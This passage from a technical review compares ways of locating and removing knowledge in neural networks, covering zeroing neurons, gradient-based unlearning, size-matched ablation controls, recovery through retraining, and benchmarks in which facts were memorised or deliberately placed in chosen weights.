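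The result depends on the retraining data containing the feature. The data also contain it when someone retrains an unlearned model on the same facts, so fast recovery is weak evidence that the facts survived. Deeb and Roger's test is less vulnerable to this problem because retraining on one half of the facts supplies no answers to the other half, but its results still need a baseline. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, each athlete played one of three sports, so a model that knew nothing about the held-out athletes could get about a third of them right by guessing. Some of the 63% recovered after causal tracing's edits may be lucky guesses.

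The best baseline is a model that never had the knowledge, such as the network Habbati and colleagues retrained without the forgotten class. After SalUn, a linear probe recognised 98.0% of the forgotten photos in CIFAR-10, but it also recognised 91.8% in the retrained network, because features learned from other animals and vehicles are good enough to separate most of the photos. Only about six percentage points of the probe's success can therefore be due to the original training on the class. The gap was about 52 points on the five-photo measure, which is much better evidence that something remained.

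Failing to find a concept can also mislead. Fel and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network and repeated the ablation at regular intervals, each time removing the feature's latest linear encoding. When they ablated at least every ten steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the feature, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network was also still using the feature, since its accuracy right after a fresh ablation was 0.80 and the best possible accuracy without the feature was 0.652. This was a single run of a toy network, but an experimenter with only the linear probe would have reported that the feature was gone.

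## How far each intervention disturbs other behaviour

If training almost any component can suppress a fact, successful suppression doesn't show which component carried it. Side effects could help identify that component if training the wrong one did more damage to the model's other behaviour. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, however, the right and wrong regions had similar trade-offs between forgetting and retention. One difficulty is that zeroing and gradient steps both disturb a good deal of unrelated behaviour wherever they are applied.

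### The "war" neuron

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023) uses gradients to choose neurons and zeroing to test them. The researchers trained a three-layer language model with 12.2 million weights on Wikipedia articles and recorded how much each training text changed the weights. They then looked for weights that changed unusually sharply on texts containing particular words. Many weights of one neuron in the last layer changed this way on texts containing "war", and some also did for "church" and "storm".

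The researchers zeroed this neuron and checked where the model's top prediction changed. Where the model predicted "war" before or after zeroing, the prediction changed 56% of the time. The figures were similar for "film" (57%), "brigade" (56%) and "song" (53%). The results therefore support calling it a "film" neuron as much as a "war" neuron, and the researchers accept that it affects predictions of many unrelated words. Zeroing a second neuron in the same part of the model also changed 24% of the predictions involving "war".

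In all five examples the researchers quote for this neuron, zeroing it made the model predict "war" where it had previously predicted the marker for a rare word. One text reads "shortly after the end of world war ii . the" and goes on to mention a wash basin. The intact model predicted the rare-word marker there, and the model with the neuron zeroed predicted "war".

Zeroing the neuron can make the model predict "war" where it doesn't fit, even if the neuron never suppressed "war". Suppose the rare-word marker has a logit of 3.0 and "war" has 2.9, and the neuron adds 0.2 to the marker and nothing to "war". Zeroing the neuron lowers the marker to 2.8, so "war" becomes the top prediction with its own logit unchanged. Concluding that the neuron holds "war" back would be like concluding that a part is a howl suppressor because Gregory's radio howls without it. An experimenter can rule this out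 by recording the logit for "war" itself. She should also try mean ablation, in case the neuron's constant output is responsible.

If the neuron does suppress "war", zeroing and a gradient step have opposite effects. Let its activation be 1 and its outgoing weight to "war" be −1. Zeroing the weight raises the logit for "war" by 1, which lowers the loss on texts where "war" is the right answer, so the target effect is negative. A gradient step raises that loss by making the weight more negative. An experimenter who looked only for components whose removal raises this loss would miss the neuron.

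Zeroing other neurons had much broader effects. Zeroing neurons that the method picked out in the second half of the first layer's MLP block changed predictions for an average of 260.5 different words, compared with 35.1 for the second half of the last layer's block. The researchers conclude that neurons in earlier layers have broader effects, but their averages only partly support this. For the first half of the block, the average was higher in the last layer (192) than in the first (179). The second half of the last block may simply have narrower effects because so little computation separates it from the prediction. The counts also include words whose prediction changed only once, so they measure the breadth of the disturbance better than its severity.

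### Circuits that matter for every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures side effects on whole tasks instead of single words. It covers five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with two to four billion weights. The six tasks are addition, true-or-false logic, working out which of two people received something, finding an object's colour in a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard ones.

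The researchers found a circuit for each task by scoring every component on 1,000 examples. A component joined the circuit if it ranked in the top 10% on at least half of them. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and again with single neurons. They then zeroed each circuit's outputs and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

specificity gap for task A = accuracy lost on A by zeroing A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A by zeroing the other tasks' circuits

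This definition varies the component while keeping the data fixed, but measuring a side effect requires keeping the component fixed and varying the data. The two approaches give the same average over all six tasks because both use the same 30 pairings of one task's circuit with another task's questions.

The researchers used two scoring methods, a version of integrated gradients and relevance patching, which changes how gradients pass backward through the network. They also repeated the test with mean ablation. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

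| Components | Scoring method | Zeroing | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Mean ablation didn't change the conclusion. Circuits made of heads and blocks had little or no specificity, while circuits made of neurons had a lot.

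Zeroing a circuit of heads and blocks found with integrated gradients reduced accuracy more than zeroing a random set of components, by an average of 56% of the intact model's accuracy. But zeroing the circuits for other tasks also impaired addition, as zeroing the addition circuit did. A random control alone would not have revealed this lack of specificity.

The size of these circuits explains much of this. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% of components on a typical addition problem included about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Zeroing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks will damage its performance on any task. The circuit's size also weakens the random control, which was supposed to contain the same number of MLP blocks as the circuit but none of its components, because only about two blocks were left to draw from.

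The neuron circuits were much smaller, averaging 2,242 of Gemma-2-2B's 239,616 neurons, or just under 1%. The comparison between blocks and neurons is therefore partly one between large and small removals. Zeroing the neuron circuits still had considerable side effects. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing a task's own neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on the colour and science tasks. Zeroing another task's neurons removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks.

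Zeroing smaller components is more selective, but it may miss most of what the model uses on any particular prompt. Across the models, the neurons in a task's circuit made up only about 4% of the top-scoring neurons for a typical example. On the task of working out who received something, zeroing the circuit's neurons did not change accuracy.

### Paris, Rome and Madrid

A gradient step can disturb related facts even though it uses the target data from the start. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* reports that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as strongly.

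They tentatively suggest that the model mostly loses its ability to process the English word "capital" in this kind of sentence. Two of their other observations fit this. Unlearning had little effect on the same sentences in languages with other alphabets. And if the step had simply lowered the logit for "Paris", we would expect the false statement "The capital of Italy is Paris" to become less likely too, but it didn't.

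In follow-up work, Sondej and Yang compared the weight update for unlearning the Paris sentence with the updates for other sentences. They used cosine similarity, so 100% means two updates point in the same direction.

| Sentence | Similarity to the Paris update |
|---|---|
| "The capital of Spain is Madrid" | 84% |
| The Paris fact in German | 54% |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16% |
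| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| More distant facts in English | about 8% |

The update for Paris was more like the update for a different fact with the same wording than like the update for the same fact in another language. A gradient computed from one sentence may therefore depend more on the sentence's wording than on the fact it states. Testing the step on paraphrases and translations would show whether it does.

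The 84% figure doesn't mean that the model forgets Madrid 84% as much as Paris. For a small step, the ratio of the effects is

side effect / target effect ≈ cosine × ‖g_O‖ / ‖g_T‖

where g_T is the gradient for Paris and g_O the gradient for Madrid. If Madrid's gradient were half as long, the ratio would be 42%. This could easily happen, because a model that is more certain of a fact has a shorter gradient for it.

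The similarity comes from the same product of activations and output gradients that produced the weight matrix stripes described earlier. For one token, the cosine between two updates is the cosine between their activations multiplied by the cosine between their output gradients. If those two cosines were 0.95 and 0.88, the cosine between the updates would be about 0.84. Sondej and Yang found that the activations were very similar across facts, and the output gradients somewhat less so.

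Side effects also depend on which component the experimenter changes. When Sondej and colleagues restricted unlearning to one kind of weight matrix at a time, changing the query and key matrices or the second matrix of each MLP block badly disrupted general performance and contributed little to unlearning. Changing the first MLP matrix, or the gating matrix in models that have one, worked best. Sondej and colleagues think this is because only these matrices can switch neurons off. If so, the better results aren't evidence that these matrices store the target.

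### Zeroing neurons, zeroing weights and using gradients

Sondej and colleagues also tried removing an ability by zeroing parts of a model directly. They used the same small model and Python code as in their normalisation test, with Wikipedia text as the other data. They compared three approaches:

- They zeroed neurons that were highly active on the target data and mostly inactive on the other data.
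- They zeroed individual weights, scoring each by the activation going into it multiplied by the activation coming out.
- They used gradients to decide which weights to change and by how much.

They describe zeroing weights as "dramatically better" than zeroing neurons, because neurons are too coarse a unit. Gradients worked better than either.

Sondej and colleagues aimed for durable unlearning, so their standard score was the loss on Python after retraining. They rejected runs in which the loss on the other data had risen by more than 0.05, so all the methods had the same limit on side effects. But a method could score badly because retraining easily undid its changes, even if it had located Python accurately. They cite earlier work in which researchers removed a concept's neurons and the models quickly relearned the concept using other neurons with similar meanings.

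The three approaches also changed different parts of the model. Rules based on activations selected the neurons and weights, whereas gradients reflect how each weight affects the loss. Zeroing might have done better on weights chosen by their gradients. The comparison is evidence about which procedure removes an ability most durably, but it doesn't show which intervention is better for testing a given component.

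One method they rejected lies between zeroing and gradient steps, because it allowed a gradient update only if the update shrank the weight. They hoped this would erase abilities instead of masking them with other behaviour, but they point out that an untrained network has many non-zero weights and no abilities. Moving a weight towards zero therefore needn't erase anything.

### A disturbance of the same size

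Comparison with a random component controls for general fragility, but it doesn't show whether the damage comes from losing the original component's information or from disturbing the network at that point. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) separates these two causes in MambaVision, an image recogniser that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image's patches in sequence.

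Mean ablation of a block with output x adds the difference Δ = average − x to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a different order. If Δ is (3, 0, −4, 0), the control might add (0, −4, 0, 3). Both changes have a length of 5 and enter at the same point, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed. A second control keeps the numbers in place and flips some of their signs. Kousar and Zia then calculate

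content effect = accuracy under the control − accuracy under the real ablation

A positive content effect means the real ablation does more damage than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size. The measurement used 50,000 photos and averaged over ten shuffles, because a single shuffle could give a misleading result.

In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block. But the shuffled controls lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, so there is no sign that the damage came from losing the block's information. Without these controls, the block would have appeared to be the most important. Only one of the 12 blocks had a significant positive content effect. Ablating it lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, compared with 0.04 for its controls.

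The method can detect content effects in other networks. In DeiT-Small, which has only attention layers, the real ablation reduced performance significantly more than the control in five of 12 layers and significantly less in two. In the first layer, shuffling reduced performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by 1.4, possibly because shuffling put large values where the network normally has small ones. The second control is useful because a size-matched control can itself put the network in an abnormal state.

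The contrast between the networks is smaller than it first appears. Ablating a MambaVision block lowered the score by only 0.34 points on average, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small, which leaves less room for a content effect. Relative to the total drop, MambaVision's content effects were about as large as those in Swin-T, another attention-only network, though still much smaller than DeiT-Small's.

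Testing blocks separately also missed their combined effect. Ablating all six attention blocks at once caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. Shuffled controls for the group lost 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for neighbouring blocks so that the disturbances could still reinforce each other. The difference shows that the blocks' information mattered, although the single-block tests had shown little sign of it.

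These experiments measured overall accuracy, so they don't test whether a block carries a particular concept. To test for the concept of Paris, an experimenter could run the real ablation and its controls on both data about Paris and other data. If the controls reduce accuracy on Paris as much as the real ablation does, the drop isn't evidence that the component supplied information about Paris.

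When the control is applied to weights, it should match the change in the component's output instead of the change in its weights, because weight changes of the same length can affect the output by different amounts. Suppose a component has weights (3, 4) and its usual input is (0.6, 0.8), so its output is 5. Zeroing changes the weights by (−3, −4) and lowers the output by 5. Flipping the sign of the second number in that change gives (−3, 4), which has the same length but raises the output by only 1.4.

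For gradient steps, a shuffled control is too weak. Among all small changes of a given length, a step along the gradient raises the target loss the most, so it will normally have a larger effect than a shuffled step even at an idle neuron. A better control is a step of equal length along the gradient for a different concept, such as Madrid when the target is Paris. The Paris step should still have the larger effect on Paris, but if the Madrid step has nearly the same effect, the result isn't specific to Paris.

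### Matching the interventions

None of these studies runs both interventions on the same components under matched conditions. The study of the "war" neuron used gradients only to choose what to zero, and Sondej and colleagues' comparison changed different neurons and weights with each method. Without matched conditions, the interventions can seem to differ far more than they do.

Suppose a component has two weights, u and v, both equal to 1. The target loss is 1 − u, and the other loss is (u − 1)² + (v − 1)². The gradient step lowers u and leaves v alone, while zeroing sets both to 0.

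| Intervention | Target effect | Side effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, u lowered by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Zeroing | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient step, u lowered by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The small step appears 20 times as selective as zeroing, but it is only twice as selective when both have the same effect on the target. The remaining difference is real because zeroing also changes v, which is unrelated to the target.

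Researchers can hold several things constant. In the discussion below *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, one of the researchers was unsure whether to match methods on computing time, disruption or the amount of unlearning. For developing methods, they preferred to stop at a small amount of disruption and compare how much each method had unlearned. For testing a component, a fair comparison could go as follows:

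1. Choose the component and the datasets in advance. Include new wordings of the target, closely related concepts and general text.
2. Vary the strength of both interventions. Shrink the component's weights gradually to zero, and separately move them along the original gradient by increasing amounts.
3. Compare side effects where the target effects are equal, or target effects where the side effects reach the same limit.
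4. Repeat both interventions on random components of the same kind and size in the same layer.
5. Add size-matched controls for zeroing and other concepts' gradients for the gradient step.
6. Measure the final effects on examples that played no part in choosing the component, the gradient or the strength.

The gradient stays fixed in the second step because recomputing it would turn the test into an optimised edit, which could build a new mechanism. If zeroing improves performance on the target, as it might with the "war" neuron, the experimenter can't match the target effects and should use a limit on side effects instead.

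That limit should be low. In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that retraining usually reversed the unlearning that happened after the loss on the other data had risen by 0.1%, but not the unlearning that happened before. They chose the threshold by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models. But a larger limit would let broad, easily repaired damage count towards the target effect. General text also contains very few sentences about Madrid, so its average loss could stay below the limit even if the model had forgotten Spain's capital. Closely related concepts therefore need a separate limit.

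## Tests where the knowledge was memorised or deliberately placed

Even a well-matched comparison of zeroing and gradient steps would not show which is right if they pick different components for Paris, because nobody knows independently where an ordinary model keeps the fact. Using a scoring method to produce the answer doesn't help. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that a second method compared with such an answer only gets credit for agreeing with the first, and both may be wrong.

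Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching a model new facts through a chosen tenth of its neurons. Other researchers have used knowledge that a network could only have memorised, or have controlled where the network stored knowledge during training.

### Mislabelled photos

Suppose a photo of a frog has the label "truck" in the training data. Nothing in the photo suggests a truck, so a network that answers "truck" must have memorised the example. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave random wrong labels to 10% of the photos in CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-9, a small image network, until it had memorised nearly all of them. They then searched for the neurons behind each answer:

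1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the chosen photo minus the average loss on a random batch of training photos.
2. Zero the neuron that this gradient ranks highest. (In convolutional layers, a "neuron" here is the whole output of one filter.)
3. Repeat until the network's answer changes.

Subtracting the loss on the batch steers the search away from neurons that every photo needs. Maini and colleagues also guarded against adversarial changes, which are small, tailored alterations that flip an answer by exploiting a quirk of the network. They averaged the predictions over five copies of the photo with random noise added, so a set of zeroed neurons that worked only for the exact pixel values wouldn't count.

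They tested 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled photos. The model's answer changed after an average of 5.1 neurons were zeroed for the mislabelled photos and 15.7 for the others. More than 90% of the mislabelled photos needed fewer than ten. The neurons were scattered over many layers, in much the same pattern for both kinds of photo. Zeroing the neurons for a mislabelled photo reduced accuracy on the rest of the training set less than zeroing those for a correctly labelled one.

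The count could be low even if many neurons store the memory, because the image's ordinary features compete with the memorised label. Suppose the mislabelled frog's ordinary features add 6 to the logit for "frog" and the memorised association adds 8 to the logit for "truck", leaving a margin of 2. A correctly labelled frog, without this competition, has a margin of 6. If each zeroed neuron lowers the trained answer's logit by 1, the mislabelled photo flips after three removals and the other after seven, even if all the neurons are equally specialised. The side effect may also be smaller because fewer neurons were removed. Comparing the damage after equal numbers of removals would test this.

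The gradients for whole layers were even less informative about location. The mislabelled photos produced gradients about as long as those from all the correctly labelled photos together, although there were only one-ninth as many of them. For most of the time the network was memorising, the cosine between the two gradients was below −0.75 in every layer. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that memorising interferes with ordinary learning. But two parts of a training loss tend to have opposing gradients near a minimum anyway, and a pattern that appears in every layer can't show which layer stores the memorised labels.

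The researchers reset one layer to its initial random weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled photos only. Although the retraining did not include the mislabelled photos, accuracy on them returned to nearly 100% for most layers, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce the memorised answers. Zeroing the same layer would probably have destroyed those answers anyway, so retraining was more revealing.

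The retraining test is informative only when the retrained layer recovers the answers. On handwritten digits, one retrained layer reached more than 70% accuracy on the mislabelled examples partway through training, then finished below 10%. A failure to recover the answers may therefore reflect the particular weights that training ended on.

### Giving each example its own neurons

Maini and colleagues also tried to decide in advance where a network would memorise. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training. Their version, called example-tied dropout, keeps a fixed share of each layer's neurons on at all times. It also assigns each training example a small set of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that example. After training, they zero these example-specific neurons.

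| Images | Before zeroing | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, correctly labelled | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, new test photos | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| Handwritten digits, mislabelled | 100% | 0.1% |
| Handwritten digits, correctly labelled | 100% | 99.2% |

For mislabelled images, accuracy here means how often the network gives the wrong label from the training data. The 3.1% is below chance, presumably because the network now often gives the true class. Accuracy on new photos even rose slightly.

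The nine points lost on correctly labelled photos are a considerable side effect. Most of the photos affected were unusual, ambiguous or wrongly labelled in the original collection, so the network may have memorised those too. The side effect shrank when Maini and colleagues increased the share of always-active neurons from 10% to 60%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled photos after zeroing rose from 84.2% to 93.0%, but the network kept slightly more of the mislabelled answers (4.9% instead of 2.9%).

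### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five localisation methods on language models. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked a random 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence.

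One method zeroed the neurons one at a time and recorded the rise in loss. Another used integrated gradients, following the neurons' activations from zero to their normal values. A third multiplied the size of each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. The other two used gradient descent to learn a mask over all the neurons, looking for a small set that could reproduce the sentence by itself.

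The table gives the share of the changed neurons that each method found when the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the model's neurons and the method could pick 0.1%.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, nearly all-or-nothing | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Learned mask, partial values allowed | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% |
| Zeroing one at a time | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% |
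| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% |
| Activation size | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Zeroing and integrated gradients got almost the same results in all three models, which makes sense because integrated gradients add up the slopes on the way to zero. In the two larger models, the learned masks did much better than either. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the masks are learned over many neurons together, which fits Shah and colleagues' finding that the effects of single removals poorly predict the effect of removing a group. None of the five methods used only the gradient at the original weights, so the benchmark doesn't test a small gradient step.

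The benchmark also lists the neurons where training stored the sentence, and these are not quite the same as the neurons the model needs to produce it. One sentence describes Gamma as a variant of the virus SARS-CoV-2. The model may produce it partly with neurons that already handled words about viruses, and zeroing one of those would raise the loss even though it isn't on the list. Some neurons on the list may also contribute nothing, because training may not have needed all of them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, and every method did better when they confined the sentence to fewer neurons.

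Their other benchmark used passages that the models had memorised during their original training, such as famous quotations, addresses and software licences. Here there was no list of correct neurons, so the researchers zeroed the neurons that each method picked in every layer except the first. They measured accuracy on the target passage and on the other memorised passages. In Pythia-2.8B, the losses in percentage points were:

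| Neurons chosen by | Share zeroed | Target passage | Other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing mask | 0.1% | 29.0 | 3.7 |
| All-or-nothing mask | 0.5% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zeroing one at a time | 0.5% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The learned mask erased the most for a given number of neurons, but neither it nor integrated gradients was consistently more selective. When the two had roughly equal effects on the target passage, zeroing the mask's neurons lowered scores on the other passages by 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 for integrated gradients. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the mask did slightly less damage to the other passages (3.8 points against 4.9).

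Chang and colleagues argue that zeroing is a stricter test of location than gradient editing, because it can change the model in far fewer ways. In support of this, zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, whereas Wang and Veitch's optimised edits often worked at random heads.

Some of the side effects fell on related text. Removing the neurons for one postal address from GPT2-XL also damaged its recall of other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the methods were imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could find a separate location for each.

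### Why a gradient can miss where training wrote a fact

LACUNA places knowledge at a finer scale, in individual weights. Boglioni and colleagues took models with one billion and seven billion weights and continued training them on ordinary text and the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups, using three as the target data and three as the other data. Training on text about a group could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, chosen for that group, while training on ordinary text could change all the eligible weights.

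The researchers then applied existing unlearning methods and checked whether the methods had mainly changed the weights assigned to the target groups. Their score is the probability that a random weight from those groups shows more sign of editing than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. SimNPO, a gradient method, suppressed email addresses in the smaller model better than the other existing methods did, but it scored only 0.515.

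Boglioni and colleagues conclude that the methods are imprecise, but a gradient could hardly have done much better at this scale. A weight's gradient is computed from its incoming activation and the gradient at its output, and neither depends directly on whether training stored anything in that weight.

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1. Training gave the first an outgoing weight of 2 to the logit for "Paris", and the second has a weight of 0. The only other candidate is "Rome", with a logit of 0, so the probability of "Paris" is 0.88.

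| Outgoing weight to "Paris" | Gradient | Change after a step with η = 1 | Rise in loss if zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |

The gradient step treats the two weights identically, although only one of them supports the answer. Zeroing and the first-order estimate, which multiplies the gradient by the weight, both distinguish them. This may help explain why integrated gradients found some of Chang and colleagues' neurons while SimNPO's changes barely favoured the right weights in LACUNA. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, including the size of the units to be found.

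Boglioni and colleagues then restricted a simple gradient method to the correct weights. It removed email addresses about as well as SimNPO and did less damage to the model's general abilities. Models edited this way also leaked the fewest addresses after the researchers retrained the models on other people's details to test whether unlearning had only hidden the information. For phone and licence numbers, though, SimNPO was just as resistant to this retraining.

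This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that the right region was no better than a wrong one, but they measured forgetting and retention, not resistance to retraining. LACUNA's main comparison also lacks a control like theirs, in which the same gradient method changes an equal number of wrong weights. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the choice of method or from changing fewer weights.

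### Training a topic into its own weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls where a network learns a topic from the start of training. The whole network processes every text, but when a text concerns the target topic, the method blocks or reduces the gradients outside a chosen region. The topic's updates therefore concentrate in that region, which the researchers zero or delete afterwards.

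Cloud and colleagues found that the separation can extend beyond the text they label. In one model, they routed only the gradients for the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, but words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once a region has learned something useful for a topic, the model also uses it on related text, which leaves less error for other weights to correct.

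Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, then zeroed those neurons. They then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary educational text to repair general damage, and for up to 20 steps on two biology texts to see whether the virology knowledge came back.

| Test text | Original loss | After zeroing | After both kinds of retraining |
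|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary educational text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Zeroing alone raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on biology, so it didn't selectively damage biology. After retraining, the loss on ordinary text was within 0.03 of its original value, while the loss on biology was still 0.18 higher. The gap remained when the researchers left out the 20 tokens, so the model hadn't merely lost those words. But the retraining used mostly ordinary text, which would favour recovery there. Zeroing a random region of the same size and repeating the retraining would show how much of the gap this explains.

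In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage with a variant called Selective Gradient Masking. Text about the target topic again updates only the dedicated weights. The model also processes some of the other text with those weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual.

They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and dedicated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block to biology. After they zeroed these, the model's loss on general topics was slightly higher than a normally trained model's, by about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less compute. Its loss on biology was higher than that of models trained without the biology articles, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology.

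The model was slow to relearn. Shilov and colleagues retrained several models on a half-and-half mixture of biology and other text until their biology loss matched the normally trained model's:

| How biology was removed | Retraining steps |
|---|---|
| RMU, which scrambles a trained model's activations on the topic | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
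| Selective Gradient Masking, then zeroing | 350 |

The masked model took as long to relearn those articles as a model that had never trained on them took to learn them, which is much better evidence of removal than the fall in performance alone. But a generally weaker model might also relearn slowly. To check this, the researchers retrained less fully trained versions of the filtered models whose general loss matched the masked model's. These then progressed much as the masked model had, so general weakness may explain part of the delay.

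Gradients can reveal a deliberately placed topic when an experimenter compares the same group of weights on two kinds of text. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target, Shilov and colleagues divided the length of the gradient by the length of the weights, the ratio that SLUG calls importance. The weights dedicated to Spanish had a much higher ratio on Spanish than on English. The remaining weights had similar ratios on both languages, even though they had learned little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the gradients' direction matters as well as their length.

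### Knowledge a model organised for itself

Selective Gradient Masking makes zeroing work unusually well, because training includes running the rest of the network with the dedicated weights set to zero. Cloud and colleagues' virology model had no such training, and zeroing badly damaged its ordinary predictions. Mild side effects in a masked model are therefore a poor guide to what zeroing would do in an ordinary one.

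Ordinary training also doesn't specifically push a network to keep topics apart. The network may use one neuron for many addresses, or spread a single memory over layers that can partly replace one another. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memory in such models may not be very localised, and Cloud and colleagues say it is very challenging to find the exact part of a trained network behind an ability.

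The kind of knowledge matters too. A wrong photo label or an invented licence number is useful for only one answer, but a model may use what it knows about Paris in questions about France, in French text and in travel advice, so the same weights could serve many purposes. Chang and colleagues similarly distinguish reciting a passage nearly word for word from knowing a fact that can appear in many forms.

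Tests with placed knowledge are therefore better at showing that a method fails than that it works. Chang and colleagues wrote a sentence into a known set of neurons in GPT2-XL, and zeroing neurons one at a time missed about 86% of them. The same procedure would probably do no better at finding the model's knowledge of Paris, which it learned from many texts and with no restriction on where to store it.
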